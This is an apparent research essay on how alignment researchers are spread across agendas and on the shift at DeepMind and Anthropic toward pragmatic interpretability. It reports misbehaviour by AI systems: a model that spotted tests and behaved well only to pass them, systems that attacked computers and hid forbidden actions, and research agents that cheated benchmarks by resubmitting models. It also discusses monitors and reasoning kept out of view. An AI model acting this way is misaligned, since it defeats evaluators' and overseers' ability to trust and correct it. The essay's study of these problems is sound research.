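| Transformative | 26 | 188 | 4% |

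The 4 percent figure depends heavily on how one classifies a few large agendas. The largest of those that are hard to classify is reverse engineering, with 100 to 200 people. Completely reverse-engineering a large model would be a transformative advance, but much of the work explains one small mechanism at a time and produces a paper within months. Whether the agenda counts as transformative depends on whether one judges it by its goal or by its typical project.

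| What counts as transformative | Share at midpoint |
|---|---|
| Theory and safety by construction | 4% |
| The same, plus reverse engineering | 10% |
| The same, plus everything unclear | 24% |
| As in the row above, leaving ordinary post-training out of the field | 30% |

The last row leaves out the 500 or more people who adjust models' behaviour after their initial training. Most work at AI companies, and many might not call themselves alignment researchers. If they are included, the transformative share could be anything from under 1 percent to about 40 percent, because the ranges are wide.

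Agendas could also be sorted by how hard they assume alignment to be. Arb Research marks some as aimed at the worst case, in which AI systems seek power and hide it well. Those with headcounts have about 230 to 675 people, or 18 percent of the total at the midpoint. But they include control and tests for deception, which give quick results, so plenty of people who take the worst case seriously are doing incremental work on it.

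### People who appear more than once

The totals greatly overcount individuals because the same person can appear under several agendas. *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), an entry on the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's website, names the same ten people as those listed under "other interpretability", and both agendas have an estimate of 30 to 60. One of the ten is Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and presumably spends little time on either agenda.

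Double counting may affect some kinds of work more than others, which would distort the shares. An engineer who tests models for deception could easily appear under three or four kinds of evaluation, while someone who has spent ten years on one theory might appear once. If people outside the transformative group appeared three times on average, and people in it appeared once, the true transformative share would be about 12 percent instead of 4.

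The review is also biased toward work the team could find. Arb Research says the review mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning things one can already write a paper about. It would probably miss a theorist with a year of private notes and nothing to publish, or an engineer whose company keeps the work secret, and it's hard to say which omission is larger. The review has no headcount for agent foundations, the study of idealised agents that served as the first example of transformative work.

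### Other counts

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) fills part of that gap by counting organisations instead of agendas. Its author estimated the full-time equivalents at each organisation from its staff page, LinkedIn and published work, and calls each estimate an intuitive guess. The estimates total 604 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety at 67 active organisations.

Three of those organisations work on agent foundations, with eight people between them. The transformative total is 24, also 4 percent, after adding the Alignment Research Center's theorists, one person each working on provably safe AI and brain-like AI, and ten people at LawZero, which Arb Research lists under guaranteed-safe AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute would have added ten more, but the table lists its technical work as closed in 2024. A separate table now lists the institute with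 five people doing advocacy.

The two rough counts reach the same figure by different methods, which makes it more credible, but both could easily be wrong in the same direction. The second count puts each organisation in a single category, so it lists all 40 people it counts at Anthropic under interpretability. Readers also thought it had missed many people at the large companies. One reader pointed out that the author kept revising past figures upwards, and worked out that the current total might be 50 to 100 percent too low. If the true total were twice as high and everyone missing did incremental work, the transformative share would fall to 2 percent.

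Paper counts from 2026 suggest that similar work dominates. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 35 percent were on interpretability, 19 percent on red-teaming (attacking models to find their weaknesses) and 18 percent on alignment training. Nearly 94 percent relied on automated metrics. This is fairly direct evidence that most published safety work gets quick feedback of the kind critics call streetlighting, though it doesn't show whether the metrics were poor guides to what matters. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading conferences since 2019. But conference papers are a poor place to look for theorists, because most of the agent foundations work that Arb Research lists consists of online posts.

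Technical work is growing by about 20 percent a year, according to both Arb Research and the count of organisations, so the 2025 figures are already out of date. Arb Research's collection grew from about 200 links in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, partly because the team looked harder. By 2025 there were so many evaluations that the team gave them their own heading.

### What researchers say matters

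In early 2024, about 125 alignment researchers answered a survey reported in AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. They rated evaluations and interpretability as the most promising research directions and theoretical approaches as the least promising. But they generally doubted that current research was on track to solve alignment, or that it covered the plausible approaches well.

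These answers are consistent, because someone can think that evaluations are the best thing to work on now and that they won't be enough. So researchers' enthusiasm for an agenda is only weak evidence that they expect it to solve the problem. AE Studio suspects that people prefer evaluations and interpretability because progress there is tangible and brings prestige, but the company itself pursues neglected approaches, and the ratings are also consistent with a sincere judgement that the work is useful.

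The sample was far from random because AE Studio recruited almost all respondents through posts on two online forums. It gave $40 to charity for each eligible response. Most respondents were under 30, and only about 40 percent had been in the field for two years or more. At the time, they generally didn't expect artificial general intelligence within five years, so their priorities may well have changed.

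O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked separately about importance and tractability, which is much more useful for dividing researchers. They invited 515 specialists, mainly authors of relevant papers, and 53 took part, a response rate of about 10 percent. For each research area, respondents said how strongly they agreed with two statements, on a scale from 1 to 5:

- Solving the area's core problems and using the solutions "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
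- An extra $10 million or so over two years would lead to significant, measurable advances.

O'Brien and colleagues ranked the areas by multiplying their average scores for importance and tractability. Six of the top ten concerned evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Eight areas scored high on importance but low on tractability. These were either security engineering, such as protecting a model from theft, or attempts to understand models deeply, such as eliciting latent knowledge.

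The ranking favours incremental work partly because of how the questions are worded, as O'Brien and colleagues partly acknowledge. Research that needs ten years can't score well on a question about progress within two years. The problem with the importance question is less obvious. Suppose one solution would cut the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point and another by 30. A respondent could strongly agree that each would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, and both would score 5. An agenda can therefore lose points for being hard to make progress on, but gain almost none for a benefit thirty times as large.

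The samples are also tiny. The top-ranked area, how abilities emerge as models grow, got a perfect score for importance from three people. Respondents were encouraged to rate only areas they knew, so the scores come largely from specialists judging their own subjects. That makes the tractability ratings better informed, but it also makes it hard to tell whether people overrate what they work on.

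More recent surveys provide little evidence about the choice between agendas. In February 2026, *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* asked people attending a summit to choose up to three sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources. Technical safety research was listed as a single item and ranked tenth of 14, chosen by 15 percent of the 58 people who answered. Advocacy and policy came first. One commenter thought the invited group represented only about 30 percent of thinking in the field. *What is the alignment community thinking* is also of limited use because it began with a panel of just 14 researchers, most of whom focus on the risk of suffering on an enormous scale.

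### If beliefs and jobs don't match

In these figures, the work that alignment researchers rate highly is surprisingly close to the work most of them do. Evaluations and interpretability are popular on both measures, and theory is unpopular on both. But a single survey can't show whether people chose work they believed in, came to believe in the work they had, or left the field because nobody would pay them to do theory.

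A gap between what researchers think matters most and what they work on would be just as ambiguous. Suppose 30 out of 100 researchers thought theory mattered most, but only 5 of those 30 worked on it. Quick results might have drawn the other 25 to easier problems. They might also be engineers who know they would make bad theorists, in which case comparative advantage explains the gap and the field gains from it. Or 20 of them might have applied for theory jobs and found nobody willing to pay them.

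One could tell these cases apart by asking the 25 what they would do with four years' guaranteed salary. Those held back by a lack of jobs would switch to theory. Those with the wrong skills would stay where they were, and could say which skills they lacked. If people had the skills and the money, and thought one more theorist would add more than one more engineer, but would still stay, bias would become a more plausible explanation, though they might just enjoy their present work more.

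### Who decides

AI companies employ many of the people doing incremental work and pay for much of the rest. Arb Research lists "most of the industry" as funding ordinary post-training, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as funding the monitoring of models' written reasoning. It lists no major AI company as a funder of any of the 11 transformative agendas in the sorting above. The companies do take some long shots, such as reverse engineering, where Anthropic and OpenAI researchers appear among the leading names. That work may suit a company that can pay for the computing power.

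Chief executives don't assign alignment researchers to agendas. Arb Research quotes Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, saying of researchers that "they're going to work on what they're going to work on". In late 2025, Google DeepMind had a public alignment agenda and OpenAI did not. Safety teams made up less than 5 percent of staff at the five companies that Arb Research compares.

Outside the companies, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy, has an unusually wide reach. It is listed under one name or the other as a funder of 26 of the roughly 70 agendas, and it also paid for the review. The 26 include three transformative agendas: guaranteed-safe AI, Yoshua Bengio's plan for a "Scientist AI" that understands the world without acting in it, and a mathematical theory of learning agents. In one call for proposals it offered $40 million across 21 research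 areas. This breadth suggests a diversified portfolio, but a misjudgement by this one organisation could affect many agendas at once. Smaller funders reduce this risk somewhat. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supports several theoretical agendas, and the Astera Institute supports Steven Byrnes's work on brain-like AI.

Government money goes to both kinds of work. The count of organisations lists about 50 technical staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, more than any other entry, and classes them all under evaluations. But the institute also funds proofs that a safety method would work given unlimited resources. ARIA, a British agency created to fund high-risk research, supports the same three transformative agendas as Coefficient Giving. Arb Research doesn't add up how much anyone spends, so a funder listed beside an agenda may have given it a few thousand pounds or many millions.

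Training schemes matter because so many researchers are new. With 600 people and 21 percent growth, about 126 join in a year. About 49 of them would have to go into transformative work to raise its share from 4 to 10 percent in that year without moving any existing researchers. The present schemes don't seem designed for this. A respondent to the summit survey described most fellowships as internship programmes for the AI companies. Dovetail, which runs a fellowship in agent foundations, has about five people, compared with 20 at MATS, a larger training programme. Summit attendees also broadly agreed in their memos that the field was shorter of talent than of money, so adding places would not solve the whole problem. If few newcomers could do good theoretical work, more fellowships would mostly produce weaker theorists.

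### Why a small share may not be too small

In the worked example based on Kitcher's model, the best share for transformative work was either 4 or 41 percent, depending on how quickly returns diminish, so today's 4 percent is not enough to show that transformative work is neglected.

Headcounts also give every researcher equal weight. Three exceptional mathematicians might achieve more on a theory of agents than thirty average ones, who would count for ten times as much. Computing needs vary even more. A theorist needs very little computing power, while an interpretability team may be unable to use another researcher without more chips for experiments. The 4 percent of researchers in transformative work might receive much less than 4 percent of the field's spending, in which case adding more of them would also be cheap.

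Funders could provide better evidence by publishing, for each agenda, how many proposals they rejected only for lack of money and what the best of those would have attempted. Others could then judge what one more researcher would add. An agenda with two hundred people could still be short of researchers if twenty excellent proposals had been rejected this way, while one with five people and no good applicants needs training or new ideas before it needs grants.

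## Interpretability teams that turned to near-term uses

Interpretability researchers can read every number in a neural network, but the numbers aren't labeled, so the researchers have to work out what each part of the network represents and how the parts together produce an answer.

Two of the best-known interpretability teams, at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, have publicly explained why they changed agendas, which headcounts alone don't show. Both hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, and both have since turned mainly to work with nearer-term uses.

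### Google DeepMind's reasons

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, is the earlier of the two explanations. Over the previous year, the team had given up complete reverse-engineering for what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team now starts with a real goal for future AI, which it calls a North Star, then chooses a proxy task on today's models that should track progress towards that goal.

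Its main example comes from Anthropic, where the rate of bad behaviour on existing alignment tests unexpectedly fell to zero with a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it was behaving well in order to pass. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic compared the model's internal activity on a prompt that suggested a test with its activity on one that suggested a real user, and subtracted the difference while the model ran. The rate of bad behaviour then rose to about 8 percent. The North Star here is to stop future models from acting differently under test, and the proxy task is to suppress that habit in a model that already has it.

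The subtracted activity might also have contained something related to bad behaviour, in which case removing it could have caused the 8 percent instead of revealing it. DeepMind doubts this but lists it as something to check. The team was impressed by how little the researchers had needed to understand about the model. The researchers had also needed a model that recognised tests this well, and none had existed a year or so earlier.

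Reverse-engineering had disappointed the team. The main methods always left some of a model's activity unexplained, and this error showed no sign of going away. When researchers switched off one part of a model to see what it did, other parts often compensated, which obscured that part's role. Existing techniques also work poorly on long chains of reasoning and repeated use of outside tools, where much of the behaviour that now matters occurs.

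DeepMind's team wants its work to be useful within about ten years. It thinks powerful AI could well arrive in two to five years, and it especially values work that would help by then because it considers those cases the most important to influence. But it would want quick feedback even if such AI were 20 years away, because it thinks long-term progress usually breaks down into shorter steps and research with feedback achieves more for the same effort.

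The team claims that an additional interpretability researcher would probably do more good on a proxy task, but it doesn't want everyone to stop reverse-engineering. It calls reverse-engineering one bet among several and can't rule out that the work would succeed with more time and investment.

### Improving the wrong number

The team had spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to express a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features". They hope each feature will stand for one recognisable thing, such as a city or a programming error. If this worked perfectly, many other problems in interpretability would become far easier.

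The team measured progress by how well the rewritten activity could stand in for the original, given how few features were active at once. New designs improved this score, but the team couldn't tell what a smaller error meant for what autoencoders would be good for. A perfect score would have been wonderful but seemed out of reach. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's leader, Nanda (2025), doubts that he learned much in the first half of that year.

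The team learned more from proxy tasks. It had predicted that a detector built from these readable features would hold up better than an ordinary one in unfamiliar situations, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders also did poorly at making a model forget chosen knowledge. But they were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, for instance that a model represents whether it knows facts about a particular person or place. The team concluded that autoencoders help when researchers don't know what they are looking for, but that simpler methods usually do better when they do. It cut back its work on autoencoders because it thought they didn't justify the effort the field was putting in.

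This complicates the usual complaint about quick feedback. In early 2024 the team was pursuing an ambitious goal and got plenty of feedback from its improving score, but nobody could tell whether a better score brought the goal closer. So streetlighting can also happen within a transformative agenda, and here the remedy was a better measure that was also fairly quick.

The proxy tasks also changed the question, though. Nanda says he went from asking whether the team was on track to find a fully interpretable decomposition of a model to asking what it could do with the technique. The results on detection and forgetting are good evidence about what the technique can do, but much weaker evidence about whether it could lead to complete understanding. A method can perform worse than simpler ones on today's tasks and still be a step towards that understanding.

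### Two weeks to follow a hunch

DeepMind's team still does some curiosity-driven research, but sets a time limit in advance. It aims for two weeks, which it calls aggressive. Researchers start somewhere that seems likely to be useful, such as the records of a new model's training, and explore freely. When the time is up, they look for a proxy task that would show whether they have found anything real. The task can be as simple as predicting the effect of a particular change to the model and then checking.

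If they can't find one, they should move on or try another approach to the same problem. Google DeepMind allows an extension, with its own time limit, but advises against a second. It also recommends talking to somebody outside the project when the time runs out. The limit is meant to make people decide whether to continue, because otherwise they can keep going for months without making that decision.

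Whether this is a good rule depends on how soon good ideas produce results. Suppose one idea in ten is good, and a good idea has a 50 percent chance of producing a result in any two weeks of work. A new idea then has a 5 percent chance of producing a result in its first two weeks. An idea that has produced nothing in its first two weeks has only a 2.6 percent chance in the next two, so a team with plenty of new ideas should switch. But if good ideas never produce results in their first three months, a team that always stops after two weeks will find none of them.

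DeepMind's team accepts that this objection might be right. Its members disagree about how much undirected work the field needs, but think some researchers should do it. They say the time limit should be longer in areas where results inherently take longer, such as designing new kinds of network.

They nevertheless expect the field to do more curiosity-driven basic science than its value justifies, because many researchers find it the most appealing kind of work. This is nearly the reverse of Wentworth's complaint that funding and recognition push people towards easy problems. Both could be happening at once, with the balance depending on how much freedom researchers have. DeepMind says it is hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering in particular is overcrowded, and headcounts alone can't settle this.

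Some researchers who do this kind of work prefer less structure. By DeepMind's account, Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not particularly helpful along the way. Lindsey's team tends to pick an odd behaviour and try everything until it understands what is going on. DeepMind considers the team unusually successful at this, but doesn't expect most researchers to be able to work this way.

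### Anthropic's reasons a year later

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey reported that Anthropic's team had also changed its priorities substantially over the previous year. Its main project had been to break models down into interpretable components and describe how these interact. It now concentrates on research it expects to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways of describing how models think.

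Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, as it had for DeepMind, but Lindsey puts more weight on the company's current needs. Developers have mostly watched for misbehaviour by reading what a model writes, including its reasoning. Newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than its earlier models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, developers will need tools for examining a model's internals.

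Claude and other AI systems had also started causing real incidents. They had attacked people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions their developers had forbidden. To explain such an incident, investigators need to know what the model was "thinking" or what in its situation led it to act that way, and interpretability researchers are well placed to find out.

So Anthropic's move could be right even if complete reverse-engineering is as promising as before. In the formula for the value of one more researcher, the importance of near-term work increased when written reasoning became less informative and the incidents began.

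The team continued to do some basic science on how models think and how training shapes their behaviour in new situations. For example, Anthropic has published a study of a "mental workspace" in Claude that holds thoughts missing from its output, and another on how the model represents emotions. Either could matter for systems built well beyond the next 18 months. A better theory of how training generalises would also help people who don't study models' internals.

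The most practical of the new tools translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text. In one test, AI agents investigating a model with a deliberately planted flaw found the cause more effectively when they had such a translator. According to Lindsey, Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools of this kind on its deployed models, though the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. A useful tool doesn't necessarily show that anybody understands the model, because its explanations can be wrong. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* points out that an explanation might say a model was reasoning about being tested when nothing of the kind was going on inside it.

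Two leading teams made much the same move, but this is not strong evidence that the move was correct, because the teams influenced each other. DeepMind's team built its argument around Lindsey's work and thanked Lindsey for comments on a draft. Both teams also work for companies that release new models every few months and are held responsible for what those models do. DeepMind's team denies that it changed course to prove itself useful to Google, and says it has a lot of autonomy. Even if that is true, people who work closely with new models will notice those models' problems before other problems.

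The teams' accounts are good evidence of why they moved, or at least of the reasons they found convincing. They can't show that the moves were right, because nobody knows what the same people would have found if they had carried on. Disappointing results would have discouraged them even if the agenda was good, as in the hot stove effect. A better test would be to compare, some years later, the contributions to safety of the teams that left reverse-engineering and the teams that stayed.

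### The case for staying ambitious

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, answered DeepMind within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao gives two reasons to aim for full understanding even when partial methods pay off sooner. One is that full understanding makes confusing behaviour much easier to diagnose. A programmer can look for a bug by printing a few values at a time, but with a debugger they may see at once that several of their assumptions were wrong. Similarly, a model's outward behaviour may not be enough to tell whether it is scheming.

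The other reason is that future AI will probably differ a lot from current models. If developers know why an alignment method works, they have a better idea of when it will stop working. Gao compares working without that knowledge to fixing software by changing settings at random until the problem goes away.

Gao also argues that ambitious interpretability has surprisingly good feedback. If researchers think they know what makes a feature active, they can replace its real activity with the activity their explanation predicts and see whether the model gets worse. If they think a small circuit (a set of connected parts) produces a behaviour, they can disable everything outside the circuit and see whether the behaviour survives. Either experiment gives a number soon after the work is done.

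Every existing method currently scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests. Researchers can't compare methods using a test that all of them fail, so they use weaker tests and try to move to stricter ones over time. The incentives work against this, because a stricter test takes more work and produces a result that looks no more impressive than the last one. Gao proposes that the field give much more credit for rigour.

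If Gao is right, ambitious work can still provide regular feedback. Gao admits that full understanding might be impossible, but someone working towards it can learn within weeks whether an explanation holds up. A funder worried about researchers drifting towards quick results could support ambitious work that has good tests. Those tests would still have to measure progress towards the goal, which the tests used in the work on autoencoders failed to do.

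Gao cites smaller circuits as evidence of progress. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, the team trains new models that are easier to interpret, which makes the comparison less direct. Gao guesses that the technique could extend to existing models, and hopes to build a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's first and very small language model.

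One commenter objected that a large model contains too much detail for people to ever fully understand it, and that answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out any hidden structure elsewhere in the model that could make the answer wrong. If researchers settle for answers that are only more reliable than today's, the commenter couldn't see why they should call their work ambitious instead of pragmatic. The commenter still wanted most of the work Gao describes to continue, so the two disagreed much less about what people should do than about where the work might lead.

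A supporter of Gao's position argued that pragmatic methods can ultimately achieve less. If developers keep selecting models that look good to a monitor, they may get models that hide things from it. Deeper understanding might let developers fix the underlying cause, and it may be harder to fool. The supporter thought an agenda should count as promising if it could produce useful results within ten years, even if its present results look very limited. DeepMind also plans for about ten years, so they mostly disagree about whether an agenda has to show useful results along the way.

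Newer work has made the ambitious agenda look more tractable. One of the obstacles DeepMind named was superposition, the idea that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons because they have more concepts than neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the field had misread its main examples of superposition. He had helped find the original example. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 percent of a language model's neurons, even by its most generous measure. From preliminary audits of a modern model, Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 percent of neurons have one main function and another 7 percent have two related ones.

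Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. The pseudonymous critic testingthewaters (2026) replied in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that they also depend on which texts the researchers used. Safety researchers most need explanations that predict what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, such as when someone gives it nonsense or tries to trick it into breaking its rules. Knowing what each neuron responds to only partly explains how billions of connections between neurons produce a decision.

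Cammarata's research still drew particular attention from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, during talks about buying or working with Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. If the hypothesis holds up, the field will have learned something important because a few people kept testing an approach that larger teams were leaving. It would also mean that DeepMind judged the next researcher's prospects on evidence that has since changed.

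### An argument about marginal progress

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected to DeepMind's post in the comments. He thought that people are steered away from important science when they ask how a project will have an impact, where their comparative advantage lies and whether the work will produce results in ten years. His examples were Newton and Darwin, who couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had invented them. Ngo complained that a generation of safety researchers had acquired a "marginalist mindset", and that much of the field was no longer trying to do work that could solve alignment.

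Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that some people believe marginal work can reduce the risk substantially. Shah thinks the vast majority of progress in the world comes from marginal work, so anyone who believes such work could be enough for alignment should generally favour it. Another commenter agreed, and expected large reductions in risk without any single piece of work "solving" alignment. Looking for bigger advances might reduce the risk even more, or it might waste a lot of time.

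Shah also argued that methods such as monitoring a model's reasoning could make the difference between a catastrophe and no catastrophe, even if nobody could be sure beforehand that they would. Ngo conceded that "marginalist" was a poor word because it covered two different things. Some safety work mainly produces evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders, and Ngo criticized this kind most sharply. Other work, including nearly all the methods Shah had named, is engineering meant to make models safer. Ngo thought that pragmatic interpretability was nominally engineering but might in practice mostly serve to persuade. Ngo wants more scientific work, which might reveal something fundamental about intelligence and, if it succeeded, would let people know in advance that a system was safe. Shah still thought that most progress comes from engineering, but noted that they were using the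 word to include a lot of what most people would call science.

Shah counted on partial safeguards to add up, while Ngo questioned whether engineering work helps on average at all, since it may also do harm. This differs from the disagreement between additive and threshold payoffs, because Ngo explicitly rejected the view that everyone will die unless somebody understands intelligence from first principles, and put the chance of catastrophe below 50 percent.

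That doubt can matter as much as a threshold. Suppose a project will either lower the risk by 2 percentage points or raise it by 2 points. If it is 75 percent likely to help, it lowers the risk by 1 point on average. If it is equally likely to help or harm, its expected effect is zero, and so is the expected effect of ten such projects. Shah believes that engineering work is clearly positive overall, while Ngo is unsure. To settle this, they would need to examine how particular projects might backfire, for example by helping a company release a dangerous system sooner.

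DeepMind thinks long-term progress is made of shorter steps that researchers can aim at, while Ngo thinks the most important breakthroughs are rarely planned. Newton and Darwin are weak evidence for Ngo's view, because we remember them for succeeding, and many other people followed their curiosity for decades and found nothing important. A fairer test would be to take a random sample of major discoveries and check whether people could have measured progress towards them a few years beforehand. Gao's position suggests the answer may vary between fields, since interpretability has intermediate tests even for its most ambitious goal.

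One commenter pointed out that curiosity had driven much of the AI progress that created the danger, and was reluctant to encourage more people to follow theirs without thinking carefully about strategy. Another thought that looking for principled solutions often produces better ideas than looking for the easiest adequate one, even for researchers who don't expect a breakthrough. This commenter thought safety researchers had probably once focused too much on principled solutions and might now be focusing on them too little.

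The case for near-term work depends on how much time is left. If decisive systems arrive in 2027, Anthropic's 18-month limit looks sensible or even generous. If they are 15 years away, a rule that favours work with early results could set the field back badly. So someone could agree with Ngo about how science works and still join a pragmatic team because they expect powerful AI soon.

### When a proxy task drifts from its goal

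A pragmatic team depends on its proxy tasks, and a proxy can stop tracking the goal behind it. DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model explicitly thinks it should lie. The detector could score very well on a benchmark full of such cases but miss a model that deceives people more subtly. The harder researchers work to raise a score, the more likely they are to exploit its quirks, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

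DeepMind recommends judging the proxy against the North Star throughout a project. Before starting, researchers should ask whether success on the proxy would convince them that they had made progress towards the North Star. Later, they should keep asking how a method could succeed on the proxy without advancing that goal, and test their method on different kinds of data. If the proxy no longer fits the goal, they should adjust or replace it.

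A review of the post, *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, supports the general approach but considers this too vague, because the post doesn't explain how a researcher would notice that a proxy had stopped working, or who should check it and when. Anthropic's tests of Sonnet 4.5 illustrate the problem. They were a proxy for alignment and had stopped measuring it. A score of exactly zero was strange enough to make people look further. If the model had recognised only some of the tests and its score had fallen from 8 to 5 percent, Anthropic might well have taken this for progress.

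A team could guard against this by measuring the same thing in two unrelated ways and treating any disagreement as a warning. It could also write down at the start what result would make it abandon the proxy, and assign the checking to someone whose project doesn't depend on the answer.

Researchers have already improved at least one proxy after noticing a flaw. In an exercise at Anthropic, some researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and others tried to discover it. The investigators could search a collection of documents that included some of the suspicious training material, so some of their solutions were little more than a clever text search, as Google DeepMind noted. A real investigator might have nothing similar to search. Anthropic's researchers later tested their text translators on the same model but withheld the training data, which made the task more realistic and harder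 to pass for the wrong reason. The AI investigators could still succeed.

Some important problems have no good proxy yet. For instance, future models might reason in strings of numbers instead of words. DeepMind considers it extremely important to detect deception in such models, but it is so unsure what they will look like that it sees little point in studying the problem now. In cases like this, it usually recommends waiting until AI has advanced further. Waiting avoids wasted effort if researchers can solve the problem quickly once suitable models exist, but they will have started too late if the solution needs years of work that must be done in sequence.

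## What changes when AI systems do the research

Researchers who wait for AI to advance could also get more help from it, because AI systems now do part of the research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a way to track how much they do. By that measure, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. If AI makes some kinds of alignment research much easier than others, the best way to divide researchers changes too.

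### Why the cost of AI labour depends on checking

Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and her time costs $150 an hour, so doing it herself would cost $450. An AI agent, meaning a model that works through a task over many steps, attempts it for $10 and succeeds 46 percent of the time. If she can check each attempt in 15 minutes, an attempt costs about $48 including her time, and a correct result costs about $103 on average. If checking takes as long as doing the task, an attempt costs $460 and a correct result averages $1,000, so it would be cheaper to do the task herself. If she can't tell a good result from a bad one, more attempts don't help.

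The success rate in this example comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), which estimates how often agents completed the research tasks OpenAI's staff gave them without human help. The Rundown AI reports that success rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Some of the improvement may come from people learning which tasks to delegate.

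Success also varied a lot by type of task. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a finished model. People can usually test such code, so a task can be easy to check and still too hard for AI, though failures do less harm when they are easy to catch.

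The best evidence of a speed-up comes from a task with a single number to improve. In METR's pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants a newer or an older model and asked them to make a training script run faster. Participants with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight.

Agents do much less of the deciding. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) estimated that agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in the research organisation, but high-level planning made up a minimal share of their output. More than half of their successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. In November, OpenAI's researchers still complained about agents' judgement. But they said the company's coding agent had helped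 generate key insights behind the training of GPT-6.2 Astra, and one had "no confidence" that people would keep their edge in ideas.

### How well AI does alignment research

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested AI agents on alignment research. They chose ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour, received the model's benchmark scores and tried again. For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours to develop each idea.

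The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips for training, while the people earned $150 an hour. The agents' methods also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the people couldn't revise an idea after seeing how it scored, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would look good by luck. Their second result is harder to dismiss. They started 30 new runs from the human ideas and 30 without them, and the two sets did about equally well, so starting from an experienced researcher's ideas made no measurable difference on these problems.

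*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that people still play a pivotal role in directing research agents, particularly in coming up with ideas, which seems to conflict with Chen's result. But its agents were creating benchmarks, while the agents in Chen's study were given existing ones. Both results make sense if people's remaining advantage is in deciding what to measure.

Chen's agents show that AI can now do some incremental work cheaply, but they can't improve a score for a failure that nobody has noticed yet. Failures that appear only after days of independent work would also take far longer than half an hour to test, so Chen and colleagues worry that AI will speed up alignment research less than capabilities research. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a lucky score. That rate is low, but these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

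The AI systems' proposals were also conventional. On sycophancy, 98 percent of them used the same basic approach, one already prominent in the literature. When a second model rejected any proposal that wasn't novel enough, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64, compared with 36 for the human ideas, and its benchmark results were at least as good. In a separate audit, the novel method did worse on sycophancy, although a similar experiment on power-seeking went much better. Still, a funder can tell an AI to explore unconventional ideas with one instruction, whereas human researchers have to consider the risk to their careers.

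### Fundamental work that a computer can check

Work that is easy to check can also be fundamental. A mathematician can state even a very deep theorem in a formal language such as Lean, in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Nobody has to read the proof, however long it is, but people still need to confirm that the statement and its definitions match what mathematicians mean.

Proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose give slower and less certain feedback. On 6 October OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model, many with formal versions. A day later it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to The Rundown AI.

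Feedback on transformative work is therefore slow partly because of how researchers state their problems. A conjecture about when a learning system keeps its goals may have taken a theorist years to settle. Once someone has written it in Lean, AI can work on it as it would any other conjecture, and anyone can check whether a proposed proof works.

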